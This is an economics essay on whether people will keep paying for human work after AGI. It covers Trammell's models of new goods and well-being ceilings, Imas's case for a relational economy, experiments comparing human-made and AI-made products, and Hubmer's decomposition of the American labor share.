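Here e is about 2.718. Each extra horse adds less than the one before, and horses alone can't raise well-being above 10. Then someone invents phones, which also cost $1 each and add well-being by the same formula. A household with $14 had been buying 14 horses and would have paid up to about $4 for its first phone. For this household, the invention works like a cut in the price of phones from about $4 to $1.

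The size of the income effect depends on how much better off people are. A household with $10 now buys five horses and five phones, which is as good as having $15.46 and only horses to buy. For a household with $13, the equivalent is $31. For a household with $14 there is no equivalent, because seven horses and seven phones give a well-being of 10.07, which no number of horses alone can reach. Another way to measure the gain is by how much money this household could lose, with phones on sale, before it was worse off than it had been without them. It could lose about $4.50. So phones are worth either about $4.50 or an unlimited amount to this household, depending on the measure.

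Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, thinks economists often miss this and assume that better inflation figures would solve the problem. Nordhaus had proposed valuing a new product by finding the income at which people would be just as happy without it. That works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, since two old loaves are just as good. It fails for goods like the phones in the example, because no income would make people as happy without them.

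Nonhomothetic CES preferences, which most of the long-range forecasts rely on, can't describe the time before an invention. If σ is below 1 and a good that hasn't been invented yet has an infinite price, the formula for spending shares holds only when well-being is zero, so everyone who lived before smartphones would have had zero well-being. If σ is above 1, enough of the old goods can always make up for the missing one, so a big enough budget could already match anything an invention gives people.

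### A ceiling that research can raise

In his Forethought essay, Trammell uses a formula much like the one for horses and adds human work to it:

well-being = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and L is the quantity of goods that people want a human to provide. N is the most well-being that machine-made goods can give, however many there are. New goods raise N, which in the example was 10 when there were only horses and 20 once there were phones as well.

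Relative prices depend on how much people value one more unit of each good. K can grow enormously, but L can't, since there are only so many people and hours. With L fixed at 1, the formula gives these shares of spending on human work:

| Quantity of machine-made goods | Ceiling stays at 10 | Ceiling roughly triples with each tenfold rise in goods | Ceiling rises as fast as the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
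| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

If nobody invents anything, people in this formula end up spending all their money on human work, even though they have only a mild taste for it. Inventions can reverse that only if they come quickly. To keep human work at 9 percent of spending while machine-made goods grew a hundredfold, the ceiling would have to rise about 18-fold.

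Trammell then adds that machines can do the inventing. Some capital goes into research, which raises N, and the rest makes goods that people already know how to make. More copies of old goods can't replace new ideas. If ideas also get harder to find, so that doubling research less than doubles the ceiling, it is best to put an ever larger fraction of resources into research. He therefore expects research to take a growing share of spending, perhaps approaching all of it, and notes that its share has already risen appreciably, while live music's has not.

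Money spent on research done by machines goes to the machines' owners. Suppose the ceiling equals the square root of the capital used for research, which is about the pace in the table's middle column. With 10 units of capital, the best split puts 53 percent into research, and human work receives 22 percent of all income. With 1,000 units, research takes 88 percent of the capital and human work receives 2 percent of income. With 10,000 units, the shares are 95 percent and 0.7 percent. Human work no longer ends up with most of the income, because research absorbs the money that people stop spending on finished goods. These figures assume that the economy divides its capital in the best way. Private firms would do that much research only if they could charge well above cost for what they invented, because a design that rivals can copy at once earns its inventor very little.

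### Songs in Mongolia and soda in America

Trammell's best-known argument for a rising ceiling is historical. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese and yurts and a few sing for a living. The economist reasons that Mongolians will get better at producing these goods until they have all they want, but that a song will always take as long to sing. The economist concludes that singing will one day absorb all spending.

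A thousand years later, nearly all spending still goes to things other than horses, cheese and yurts. Trammell says this is because people invented goods that no quantity of those three could replace. Most people who already had plenty of horses would rather have their first car or smartphone than twice as many horses. The Mongolian economist was right about the goods on the list but didn't expect new ones to be invented.

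But this story covers only what people buy, not who makes it. Cars and smartphones took a great deal of human work, so wages stayed high even though almost nobody sang for a living. Trammell thinks the same pattern of spending would have very different consequences after AGI, because the new goods wouldn't need that work.

Coca-Cola's history illustrates the argument on a smaller scale. If 7Up and Coke were the only sodas, and 7Up became ever more plentiful while the supply of Coke stayed the same, the price of 7Up would eventually fall faster than its quantity rose, and Coke's share of soda spending would grow. The Coca-Cola Company can also hold back supply to keep its price up, which workers could do only through a single union covering every industry. Yet Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent now.

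Other companies kept launching different drinks and made only as much of each as was profitable, rather than flooding the market with 7Up, which would have been unprofitable. Without those new drinks, Coke's price could have kept rising, and so would the reward for inventing something people liked nearly as well. Trammell thinks this is why products in fixed supply rarely come to make up most of an economy, and he gives energy and farmland as other cases where people found substitutes once scarcity made it worthwhile.

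Trammell admits that a person's involvement in a product may not be like a soda brand. People pay more to watch human chess players than to watch much stronger programs, and he thinks it conceivable that even "a quintillion-dollar effort" would fail to produce entertainment that people preferred to the best human players. But he sees human identity as a weak defense in general, because people are also attached to Coke's identity, and that didn't stop it from losing market share.

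### Whether today's rich show what people will buy

Imas's forecast relies partly on the fact that rich people today spend a larger share of their money on human services than other people do. In the comments under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that this confuses having a bigger budget with living in a later economy, where there are more things to buy. Studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income of the time would not tell us how an American with $40,000 spends money in 2026.

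Imas replied that the medieval rich are a poor comparison because they weren't choosing between handmade goods and cheap automated ones. Today's rich do have that choice, along with an enormous variety of manufactured products, and they still lean toward human services. He concluded that more variety doesn't eliminate the preference, and that many of the new varieties will be human services.

Trammell answered that the rich of any period buy more human services only because nobody has yet invented the products they would prefer. The middle class of the future might therefore spend less on human services than today's billionaires do, despite being richer. Imas said he didn't mean that billionaires' spending literally reveals what people will buy after AGI. Trammell has the better case on this narrow question, because surveys of current buyers can't include products that don't exist.

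Imas's stronger reply was that performers are a misleading example and that the whole relational sector should count, including care and teaching. Machines may take over many of the tasks in those jobs, but he expects the personal part to become the main thing people pay for. Trammell conceded that if medicine or a coffee shop's service is partly relational, the relational share may have risen over time while the performers' share did not. In that case, new inventions would have failed to displace human work over a long stretch of history.

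Teaching and nursing grew when no machine could do either job, so it's hard to know whether people wanted a person or had no alternative. Trammell and Imas also both cite Hubmer's study of the American labor share, which fell even though richer households buy more labor-intensive goods. Trammell reads this as a sign that technology can outweigh the effect of rising incomes. Imas thinks it is consistent with a labor share that shrinks but remains substantial.

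At least under Trammell's formula, new kinds of human service would help Imas's case less than new machine-made goods would help Trammell's. When machine-made goods and their ceiling have both risen to 100, human work gets 1 percent of spending. Adding any number of new human services, each as good as the existing one, would raise that share to at most 2.6 percent. People would enjoy the variety, but there would be no more hours of human work to sell. The limit would not hold if the new services were worth much more per hour than the old ones, but the formula assumes they are not.

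### Computing as a test case

Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent.

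Trammell described to Patel a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the observation that computing power keeps doubling at a regular pace. In this version, the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Smartphones, streaming and cloud services all arrived after 2000 and created new uses for computation, but not fast enough to keep up with the supply.

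AI may have interrupted the usual fall in computing prices. Patel pointed out that the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) tracks the prices that cloud companies list. For the group of chips that includes the H100, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. If it had halved every 18 months, it would have been about 50 cents. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the chips on offer changed. The median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

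The price and quantity of this kind of computing are both rising, so people are spending more on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes computing and AI services as an increasingly important source of demand in the United States, though the figures can't separate AI from other digital services. Jones and Tonetti's series on computers' share of income shows no rebound so far. Imas took the chip prices as an example of Trammell's point about variety, because a new use for capital had appeared and demand had jumped. He said "the ultimate question" is how many more uses people will find.

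As production of a good grows, its share of GDP can rise or fall. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel, but its share rose as production grew a thousandfold, because people found uses for it in cars, jet engines and plastics. Computers' share fell for most of the past 25 years, even as production grew. Trammell expects AI to be more like oil, since a machine that can do anything a person can do should be easier to find uses for than any earlier product. Still, the computer data show that even a very versatile machine can lose share for decades.

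### Who pays for the inventions

Firms invent things they expect to sell, so the income effect also influences which new goods appear. In *Engel's Treadmill* (2023), rising incomes turn luxuries into necessities, and innovators move on to the next luxuries. The resulting growth raises incomes again, and the process repeats. If AGI's gains went mainly to a small group, innovators would have to cater to that group's tastes.

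In *The Innovation Engel Curve*, Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) examined what the richest Americans buy. Using a financial technology company's data on 2.1 billion transactions by 604,499 households between 2015 and 2019, they matched sellers' names to American patents granted in earlier years. For each household, they averaged the sellers' patent records, weighting each seller by its share of the household's spending. A higher average means that more of the household's money went to innovative firms.

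The top 1 percent of households by income bought a bundle that was 35 percent less innovation-intensive than other households', measured by patents weighted by citations. The gap was 22 percent when measured by the patents' estimated market value, which was available only for listed companies, and 30 percent when the researchers extended those estimates to other firms. They also identified 33,762 luxury firms that made more than half their sales to the 1 percent of households that spend the most. About 30 percent of those households' spending went to these firms, compared with less than 1 percent of everyone else's. On average, the luxury firms had less than half as many patents as other firms.

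In a growth model by Carvalho and colleagues, people can have enough of any one mass-market product, and the rich, once they do, spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods that artisans make by hand. When inequality rises, firms sell fewer mass-market products in total and earn less from each new one, so they invent fewer. American growth per person fell from 2.13 percent a year in the 1980s to 1.65 percent in the 2010s. In the model, rising inequality accounts for 40 percent of that fall, or about 0.2 percentage points a year.

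Patents are a crude measure of invention because restaurants, hotels and fashion houses rarely patent what they create, so the richest households' purchases may be more innovative than their patents indicate. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017) found nearly the opposite pattern in American retail. Companies launched more new products for households earning above $100,000 than for those earning below $30,000. Competition from these launches held down the prices of existing products, so annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for the higher-income group. Both findings could be right, because the top 1 percent in Carvalho and colleagues' data earned about $546,000 a year on average, and firms may well invent a lot for the upper middle class and less for the very rich.

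*Transforming Luxury to Necessity* argues that inequality also slows growth by drawing research toward premium products and away from making basic goods more cheaply. The rich get plenty of new products in this account, while in Carvalho and colleagues' model mass-market invention dwindles because the rich don't buy enough.

If a few people received most of AGI's gains, Carvalho and colleagues' model would support Imas's forecast over Trammell's, since spending would shift to handmade goods and fewer new machine-made ones would appear. But this result depends partly on the assumption that only people can make exclusive goods. The model also takes the cost of inventing a good as given. If AI made research much cheaper, that would tend to increase the number of new machine-made goods, because firms could profit from inventions that sold fewer copies.

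### Why real GDP can miss the change

Forecasting how far people will move along an Engel curve requires a measure of how much richer they will be, usually real GDP or real consumption. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell argues that this figure can be badly misleading when progress comes from new goods.

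In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But as food becomes plentiful, spending shifts toward quartets, and measured growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. If the quartets later vanished, measured GDP would fall below what it would have been if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food.

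Rapid invention may slow measured growth in practice, too. Researchers who have to improve many products can give less attention to each, and a new product often starts out expensive and hard to make in quantity. Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already cost nothing, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In this economy, each good's output eventually explodes, but by then people spend almost nothing on it, so measured growth stays constant forever. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) also explains steady GDP growth by a constant flow of new goods, without requiring quantity, quality or variety to grow exponentially.

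These are constructed cases, and Trammell agrees that real GDP is a good guide when people compare countries in the same year, or one country over a few years or several centuries. His claim is about comparing possible futures, in which an AI-driven economy could transform people's lives with modest measured growth, or grow explosively by making vastly more of what people already have. He thinks there is a one-in-two chance that measured growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate, including a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or the human touch, permanently limits growth. Banning paid human work would remove the human touch as a limit and might raise measured growth, but it would also make people worse off.

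### What higher productivity would be for

Most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, complains that few examine what the higher productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from solving problems people still have, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved its problem. Between the mid-19th and the late 20th century, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. People depend on electricity completely, but generating it makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing makes up 0.5 percent.

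Coyle expects AGI's share of the economy to fall and value to shift toward human relationships and handmade things. Her historical examples support the first prediction better than the second. When light became cheap, people spent much of what they saved on other products, from refrigerators to films, and many of those products ran on electricity. People still had to invent the refrigerator and build it in factories, but under the premise of AGI, machines could do both.

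## What people might still pay for: human work, land, time and status

Coyle's second prediction is that value will shift toward human relationships and handmade things. Whether it does depends on how much people will pay for another person's work once machines can do the same job for almost nothing, and on what else they will want to spend the money on.

### How a mild taste can take most of the money

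Trammell's Forethought essay begins with a simpler version of his formula for well-being. Nobody invents anything in it, so machine-made goods can never raise a household's well-being above 10:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is again the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work, which can add 1 to well-being at most.

One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10 × e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as K grows, while one more unit of human work always adds e^(−L), because L is fixed. With L at 1, the formula gives:

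| Quantity of machine-made goods (K) | Price of a unit of human work, in machine-made goods | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

In the last row, human work takes 99 percent of spending but provides only 6 percent of well-being. The household has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, so even something it likes only slightly becomes very expensive compared with those goods. Other formulas give the same result if they limit how much machine-made goods can raise well-being.

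Human work is also a luxury here. At the prices in the third row, a household with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none, the average household spends 52 percent of its budget on it, and a household with ten times the average budget spends 81 percent.

Trammell thinks standard models of economic growth underrate the possibility that people will keep paying for human work. These models usually treat everything the economy produces as one good, which people can either consume or turn into machinery. In such a model, human work keeps its share of income only if machines can't build more machines without people. He finds it more plausible that machines will build machines unaided while people still want some things from one another. Machine-made goods would then multiply as fast as possible, which would speed up the shift in spending toward human work.

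### What richer households buy now

If human work is a luxury, richer households should already spend a larger share of their budgets on it. The survey data Imas cites on dining out, entertainment and education fit this prediction, as does Hubmer's study, which counts the work in the whole supply chain of each of 362 goods.

Neither finding shows that buyers want a person to do the work. A restaurant meal needs cooks and waiters because machines can't yet replace them, and the price also covers the ingredients and the building. A place at an expensive college gives a student access to teachers, but also a credential that most people don't have. The surveys record which goods require human work now, and AGI would change which goods do.

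Coffee shops are a better test, because machines that make good coffee already exist. Starbucks cut staff and automated more of the work, decided this was a mistake, and now hires more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats led more customers to stay. Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy* similarly argues that vending machines could do the work of baristas, but people go to coffee shops for the shop and the barista. Of the changes Niccol listed, though, only the handwritten notes need a person.

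Estimates of how much of this kind of work already exists vary widely. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, according to Trammell, slightly less than mining at 1.2 percent. Wages in the arts sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly 1 percent of all pay. Imas's broad list covers nearly 50 million jobs, more than a quarter of the American total, mostly because it adds teachers, nurses, waiters and similar workers.

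### Paying for what others can't have

Imas's forecast depends partly on people's desire to have what others can't. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested for this desire with real money. In the first of their four experiments, 118 people at a university could spend some of the $15 they had just earned on a T-shirt designed for the study. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die and publicly barred some of the group from buying.

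The experimenters asked each person to write down the most they would pay, then drew a price at random. Anyone whose figure was above that price got the shirt and paid only the price drawn, so people had no reason to understate or exaggerate. When some people couldn't buy the shirt, the median figure was $5, up from $2.50 when everyone could, and the mean was nearly 50 percent higher.

In an online experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for a print of a painting, first if everyone could buy it and then if a random 40 of them could not. The median rose from $4 to $6. Imas writes in the essay that it nearly doubled here too, but the increase was 50 percent. Just over half the participants offered more when others could not buy the print, and about a fifth offered less.

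Another experiment, with 446 people, shows that the value came from having something that other people wanted and couldn't get. Each participant faced three scenarios, in which one, two or three other people might lose the chance to buy the print. When participants knew that the others wanted it at least as much as they did, their average offer rose from $3.67 with one other person to $4.35 with three. When they knew that the others wanted it less, their offers didn't rise.

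But none of these experiments compared human-made goods with machine-made ones. A company with a fully automated factory could also make only 60 shirts for 100 buyers, and luxury brands already destroy undamaged stock to stay exclusive. The desire for exclusivity supports demand for human work only if people see human work as harder to copy.

Imas reports evidence for this from an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21 percent. Imas concludes that any involvement of AI makes a work seem reproducible, however few copies exist. He told Patel that the number of copies made "no difference" to the AI print, which is a stronger claim than the one in his essay.

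If a human-made print and an AI-made print would each sell for $10 in a large edition, the human-made one would sell for $14.40 as a single copy and the AI-made one for $12.10. The extra $2.30 would cover little of an artist's working day, and an artist who sells only one copy can't spread the cost over many buyers. The true gap may be larger, since Imas told Patel that people valued the unique human-made print much more than the unique AI one. It would also grow as buyers became richer, but the experiment can't show how fast.

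### When buyers learn who made it

In opinion studies, people usually say they prefer human work. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes one such study of art buyers. When people have to pay, the preference often disappears.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Half believed that Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, had written it, and the rest knew that it came from ChatGPT. The second group rated the story as less authentic, more predictable and less deserving of publication. Both groups then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The groups' answers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and neither difference was statistically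 significant.

Afterwards, 37 percent of participants said they would have paid more for human writing or less for AI writing. The AI label didn't significantly change what these people paid either. But everyone had already read half the story, so the experiment doesn't show how many readers would refuse to start a book by an AI. They also chose in private, where paying extra for human writing couldn't impress anyone.

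Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found that AI-designed games could sell for more than human-designed ones. In three studies with 1,025 people, participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games by sending the same agent a single idea. Other participants then stated what they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by professional designers and other creative workers did better than the amateurs' games but worse than the AI's.

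The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment had no effect either. The buyers had noticed the labels, because they correctly recalled who had designed 93 percent of the games. Amateur designers had expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more.

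This experiment is a weak test of a preference for human work in one respect, because the human designers also used AI to write the code. If any AI involvement makes a product feel like a commodity, as Imas argues, none of the games would have had much human appeal. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that their results may not apply to star musicians or authors, or to cases where the buyer gets to know the maker.

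Physical art has also produced a null result. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) set out to auction human-made and AI-made pictures, chosen so that people couldn't tell which were which. The title of their later paper describes the result as "consumer indifference between human and AI production". This is harder to reconcile with Imas and Mandel's findings than the games are, because the buyers were bidding for art. One possible explanation is that people pay for human work mainly when it is one of a kind.

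Market evidence on ordinary pictures is similar. Research by Goldberg and Lam, summarized by Stanford's business school, suggests that AI images are substitutes for human-created ones. Goldberg worries that AI could squeeze people out of such markets, though he and Lam don't think their findings justify a ban.

Buyers can enjoy stories, games and pictures without meeting the people who made them, but most of the jobs on Imas's list are services in which the customer deals with the worker directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) tests a situation closer to those jobs. In two of its studies, with 944 participants in the final analysis, people talked in real time about their feelings to either another participant or an AI (ChatGPT in one study and Claude in the other). The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, but talking to it changed people's preferences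 even when they hadn't chosen it. The human listeners were strangers, so the result is weak evidence about therapists or friends. But if using a machine changes what people want, a survey taken before the machines are common will be a poor guide to later demand.

The experiments on payment use small sums and brief encounters to estimate how much extra people with today's incomes would pay for human work at one moment. To forecast spending after AGI, economists would need to know how many buyers would leave their human teacher or nurse as the machine alternative became ten or a hundred times cheaper, and how that number would change as buyers became richer. A buyer who would pay at most $20 more for a person will switch to the machine once the price gap exceeds $20. If wages rise with the rest of the economy, the gap will widen even if machines get no cheaper.

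### Other things that stay scarce

In Trammell's formula, human work gains a larger share of spending only because its quantity is fixed, so other things in fixed supply would gain too. Suppose we add land as a third term, with a fixed quantity and the same appeal as human work. Once machine-made goods are plentiful, land and human work split nearly all spending evenly. If land has three times the appeal, human work gets a quarter. Adding other scarce things that people like would reduce human work's share further.

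Trammell lists natural beaches, historical objects, restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets as candidates. Patented products and new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce are also candidates. Land seems the strongest candidate today, because housing was one of the most income-sensitive parts of the budget in Comin and colleagues' household estimates, and machines can't add plots beside a popular beach. But machines can make other places more attractive, and better transport can bring more land within reach of a city.

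Historical objects can be extremely valuable and still account for very little of total spending. Trammell puts the value of the *Mona Lisa* at about $900 million, perhaps more than all its prints and replicas together, but less than *The Da Vinci Code* earned in theaters.

Natural resources also matter because machine-made goods need metals, energy and land for factories, and shortages of any of these could keep the goods from becoming plentiful. If shortages held K at 5 in the table, human work would stay at 52 percent of spending and never reach 99, and some of the remaining 48 percent would go to the owners of the scarce resources. Materials are a minor expense now, with mining at 1.2 percent of GDP, but the arts are just as small, so current size is no more reason to dismiss one than the other.

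### Contests

Some goods can keep their share of spending without being scarce, because buyers care about having more of them than their rivals do. Trammell calls these contest goods. His examples are weapons, hacking and cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, beauty products, and the promotion of a religion or political cause.

Suppose two companies are fighting a $100 lawsuit, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. If each has bought q hours of work, one more hour raises a company's chance of winning by about 1/(4q), which is worth $25/q. Each company keeps buying until an extra hour is worth no more than it costs. The price of an hour then equals $25/q, so each company spends $25.

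The amount each company spends doesn't depend on the price of an hour of legal work. If AI makes legal work 100 times cheaper, each company buys 100 times as much, still spends $25 and has the same even chance of winning. A company that spent less would lose more often, so neither company can keep the savings. In general, spending on a contest good doesn't change with its price if its value per unit halves when everyone's use of it doubles, just as spending shares don't change when the elasticity of substitution is 1.

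Real contests can depart from this in either direction. Trammell suggests that once both sides have studied a legal case thoroughly, the strength of the evidence decides it and more lawyering is nearly useless. Spending on law would then fall as legal work got cheaper. In war, by contrast, if both sides have so much equipment that luck hardly matters, the bigger army almost always wins. An extra unit then stays valuable however many there already are, and the military's share of spending could keep growing.

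Neither company in the lawsuit would sensibly spend more than the $100 at stake, so spending on lawsuits keeps up with a growing economy only if the sums in dispute grow too. That seems likely for lawsuits over property and for competition between companies, but less likely for disputes between neighbors about a fence.

Contest goods, which people buy to compete with rivals, could also take spending away from human work. If a rival hires a million AI lawyers, a company has to hire as many, which leaves its owners less to spend on things like concert tickets. The money goes to human workers only if people insist on a human in the contest, as they might with a trial lawyer or a priest.

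Status works much like a contest. Buyers in Imas and Madarász's study valued a print more when others missed out on it, and making everyone richer doesn't reduce the number of people who miss out. This supports Imas's view that the desire for status is hard to satisfy. But people can also seek status by buying beachfront land, old masters or a cleared flight path, and the very rich can seek it simply by owning more than their neighbors, so human work would have to compete with all of these.

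### Wants that don't run out

People may keep wanting more years of life after they have enough cars, clothes and furniture. If each additional healthy year is worth about as much as the one before, they would go on paying for medical technology that could keep adding years. Trammell also mentions changes to the brain that would let people experience more well-being in the same amount of time.

Philanthropy is the clearest case, because a donor who gains little from buying more for herself can still help others. Trammell imagines a total utilitarian living after people have learned to create happy artificial minds. She thinks the world gets better in proportion to the number of happy lives in it. Suppose that each unit of machine capital she spends on creating these minds adds 0.1 to her own well-being, however many minds she has already funded. She buys machine-made goods for herself until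 another unit would add less than 0.1, which happens at 4.6 units, and spends the rest of her capital on minds.

For her, the value of another unit of capital never falls below 0.1. If everyone were like her, human work would receive 27 percent of spending with 10 units of capital per person and 0.4 percent with 1,000. Without the philanthropy, it would receive nearly all spending in both cases. The example depends on unsolved problems in engineering and the philosophy of mind, and few people are total utilitarians. But any cause that a donor thinks can always use more money would have the same effect, and a few very rich donors could be enough to produce it.

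### The hours in a day

Human work could also lose its value even if nothing else were scarce, because enjoying it takes time. Trammell takes this point from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1965 that people often give up more in time than in money to consume something. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, including many he would mildly enjoy. He expects riders who prefer Waymo's driverless cars to refuse an Uber with a human driver even if it were free.

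He turns this into a formula:

well-being = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

In this model, people divide their time between human-provided and machine-made experiences. An hour with a human provider is worth 1, and an hour with machine-made experiences is worth N × (1 − e^(−K)), where N is their quality and K is their quantity. Once the machine-made hour is worth more than 1, people want no human-provided experiences, and the price of human work falls to zero. If N is 2, this happens when K reaches about 0.7. If N is less than 1, it never happens, however large K grows.

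Both of Trammell's formulas limit the supply of human work. In the first, attending a concert costs people only money, so scarcity makes the concert expensive. In the second, every concert also takes time away from something better, so scarcity doesn't make it expensive.

The sudden drop to zero comes from assuming that every hour with a human provider is worth the same. If the first hours were worth more than later ones, demand would shrink gradually. For example, if the value of human-provided time were 2√L instead of L, people would spend a quarter of their time on it when machine-made experiences were worth 2, and 1 percent when they were worth 10. Few people would want to spend every waking hour with machines, so the gradual version seems more realistic. Even then, people would spend very little time with human providers if machine-made experiences kept improving.

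Apps may already be competing for users' limited time. Zhang estimates that AI coding agents had increased the number of new smartphone apps by about 160 percent by April 2026, compared with two years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Over the same period, the number of apps with more than 10 reviews fell significantly. Many of the new apps may be bad, but even good ones would have to take time from something else.

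Appetite and space are limited too, as time is. A meal cooked by a person uses up appetite that could go to a tastier or healthier one, and handmade furniture takes up room in the house. Trammell also cites Yanagimoto's argument that people have fewer children partly because other uses of their time keep improving while raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever. Medicines that let people sleep less or eat more would ease the limits on time and appetite, but machines could make those medicines, so they would also compete for people's money.

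Technology can also make time with people more enjoyable, as good sound systems have done for concerts. Trammell doubts that this will help human performers much once robots are indistinguishable from them, because the same equipment would improve a robot's concert too.

The argument about time applies best to entertainment. Childcare frees parents' time rather than using it, and a patient too ill to do much else gives up little by talking to a nurse. But machines that looked after children equally well would save parents just as much time, so human childminders would keep the work only if parents wanted a person to do it.

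## Who is paid and who is better off

When a parent chooses a human childminder over a machine, the money goes to a worker instead of the machine's owner. Each good has a labor content, the fraction of its price that becomes pay somewhere in its supply chain. The labor share of the whole economy is the average labor content of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each, so it depends on choices like the parent's.

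Suppose a restaurant spends 50 cents of each dollar of sales on suppliers and 35 cents on staff. If 60 percent of what the suppliers receive ends up as pay, at their firms or further up the chain, that adds 30 cents, so the meal's labor content is 65 percent. If the restaurant replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning firm that works the same way, its payroll shrinks but the meal's labor content stays the same.

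The table gives American averages for 1982 to 2012 from Hubmer's 2023 supplement to *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, an article about the long-run path of the American labor share.

| What people buy | Labor content | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 17% | 0.46 |
| Utilities | 43% | 0.70 |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 56% | 0.44 |
| Cars, electronics and similar manufactures | 66% | 1.17 |
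| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 66% | 1.97 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 71% | 1.68 |
| Health care and social assistance | 75% | 1.35 |
| Education | 79% | 1.43 |

Moving a dollar from housing to health care raised pay by 58 cents. Moving it from cars and electronics to arts and entertainment barely changed pay, because a car took as much paid work per dollar as a night out. After AGI, the paid work in a car would fall toward zero, while the paid work in a live concert might stay high, so choices between them would start to affect wages a great deal.

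### Richer buyers and a falling labor share

Most of the labor-intensive items in the table are luxuries, so economic growth should raise the labor share. Yet the American labor share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer (2023) explains both periods by two opposing forces, the income effect and cheaper machines. The figures that follow come from the fuller account in a draft, Hubmer (2018), which covers 1950 to 2007.

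He worked out the labor content of more than 360 goods from government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. He matched the goods to the spending of 91,894 households surveyed between 1980 and 2015. The labor content of what households bought was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. That gap is about as large as the whole fall in the labor share.

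To estimate the opposing force, Hubmer needed to know how readily firms replace workers with machines. The price of equipment and software, relative to consumer goods, fell by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and 6 percent a year afterwards, while the price of buildings barely moved. Capital costs therefore fell much more for producers that rely on equipment than for those that rely on buildings. The labor content of the equipment-reliant producers' goods also fell faster, and the entire decline in labor content after 1982 was proportional to how much equipment went into each good.

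His estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor run from 1.25 to 1.67, and he uses 1.35. At that value, when machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by 15 percent. Their spending on machines then rises by about 4 percent relative to their spending on pay, so the labor share falls.

Hubmer's rule for the labor share, s, combines the two forces:

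change in s = (η − 1) × s × (1 − s) × (change in the cost of capital relative to labor) + growth × covariance

The parameter η is a weighted average, with most of the weight on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers and a small weight on how readily consumers switch between goods. The covariance measures how strongly goods with high income elasticities also tend to have high labor content. If luxuries and necessities had the same labor content, the covariance would be zero and growth would not change the labor share.

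He then ran the model without the income effect, and again without either the income effect or consumers' responses to prices, to find how much each contributed.

| Change in the labor share, percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with machines | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Income effect | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Consumers switch to goods that got cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
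| Model total | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The income effect was nearly as strong after 1982 as before. The labor share fell because machines got cheaper twice as fast as they had before 1982. Consumers' responses to prices contributed little to the fall, but they account for most of the predicted change in forecasts of an economy with nearly free goods.

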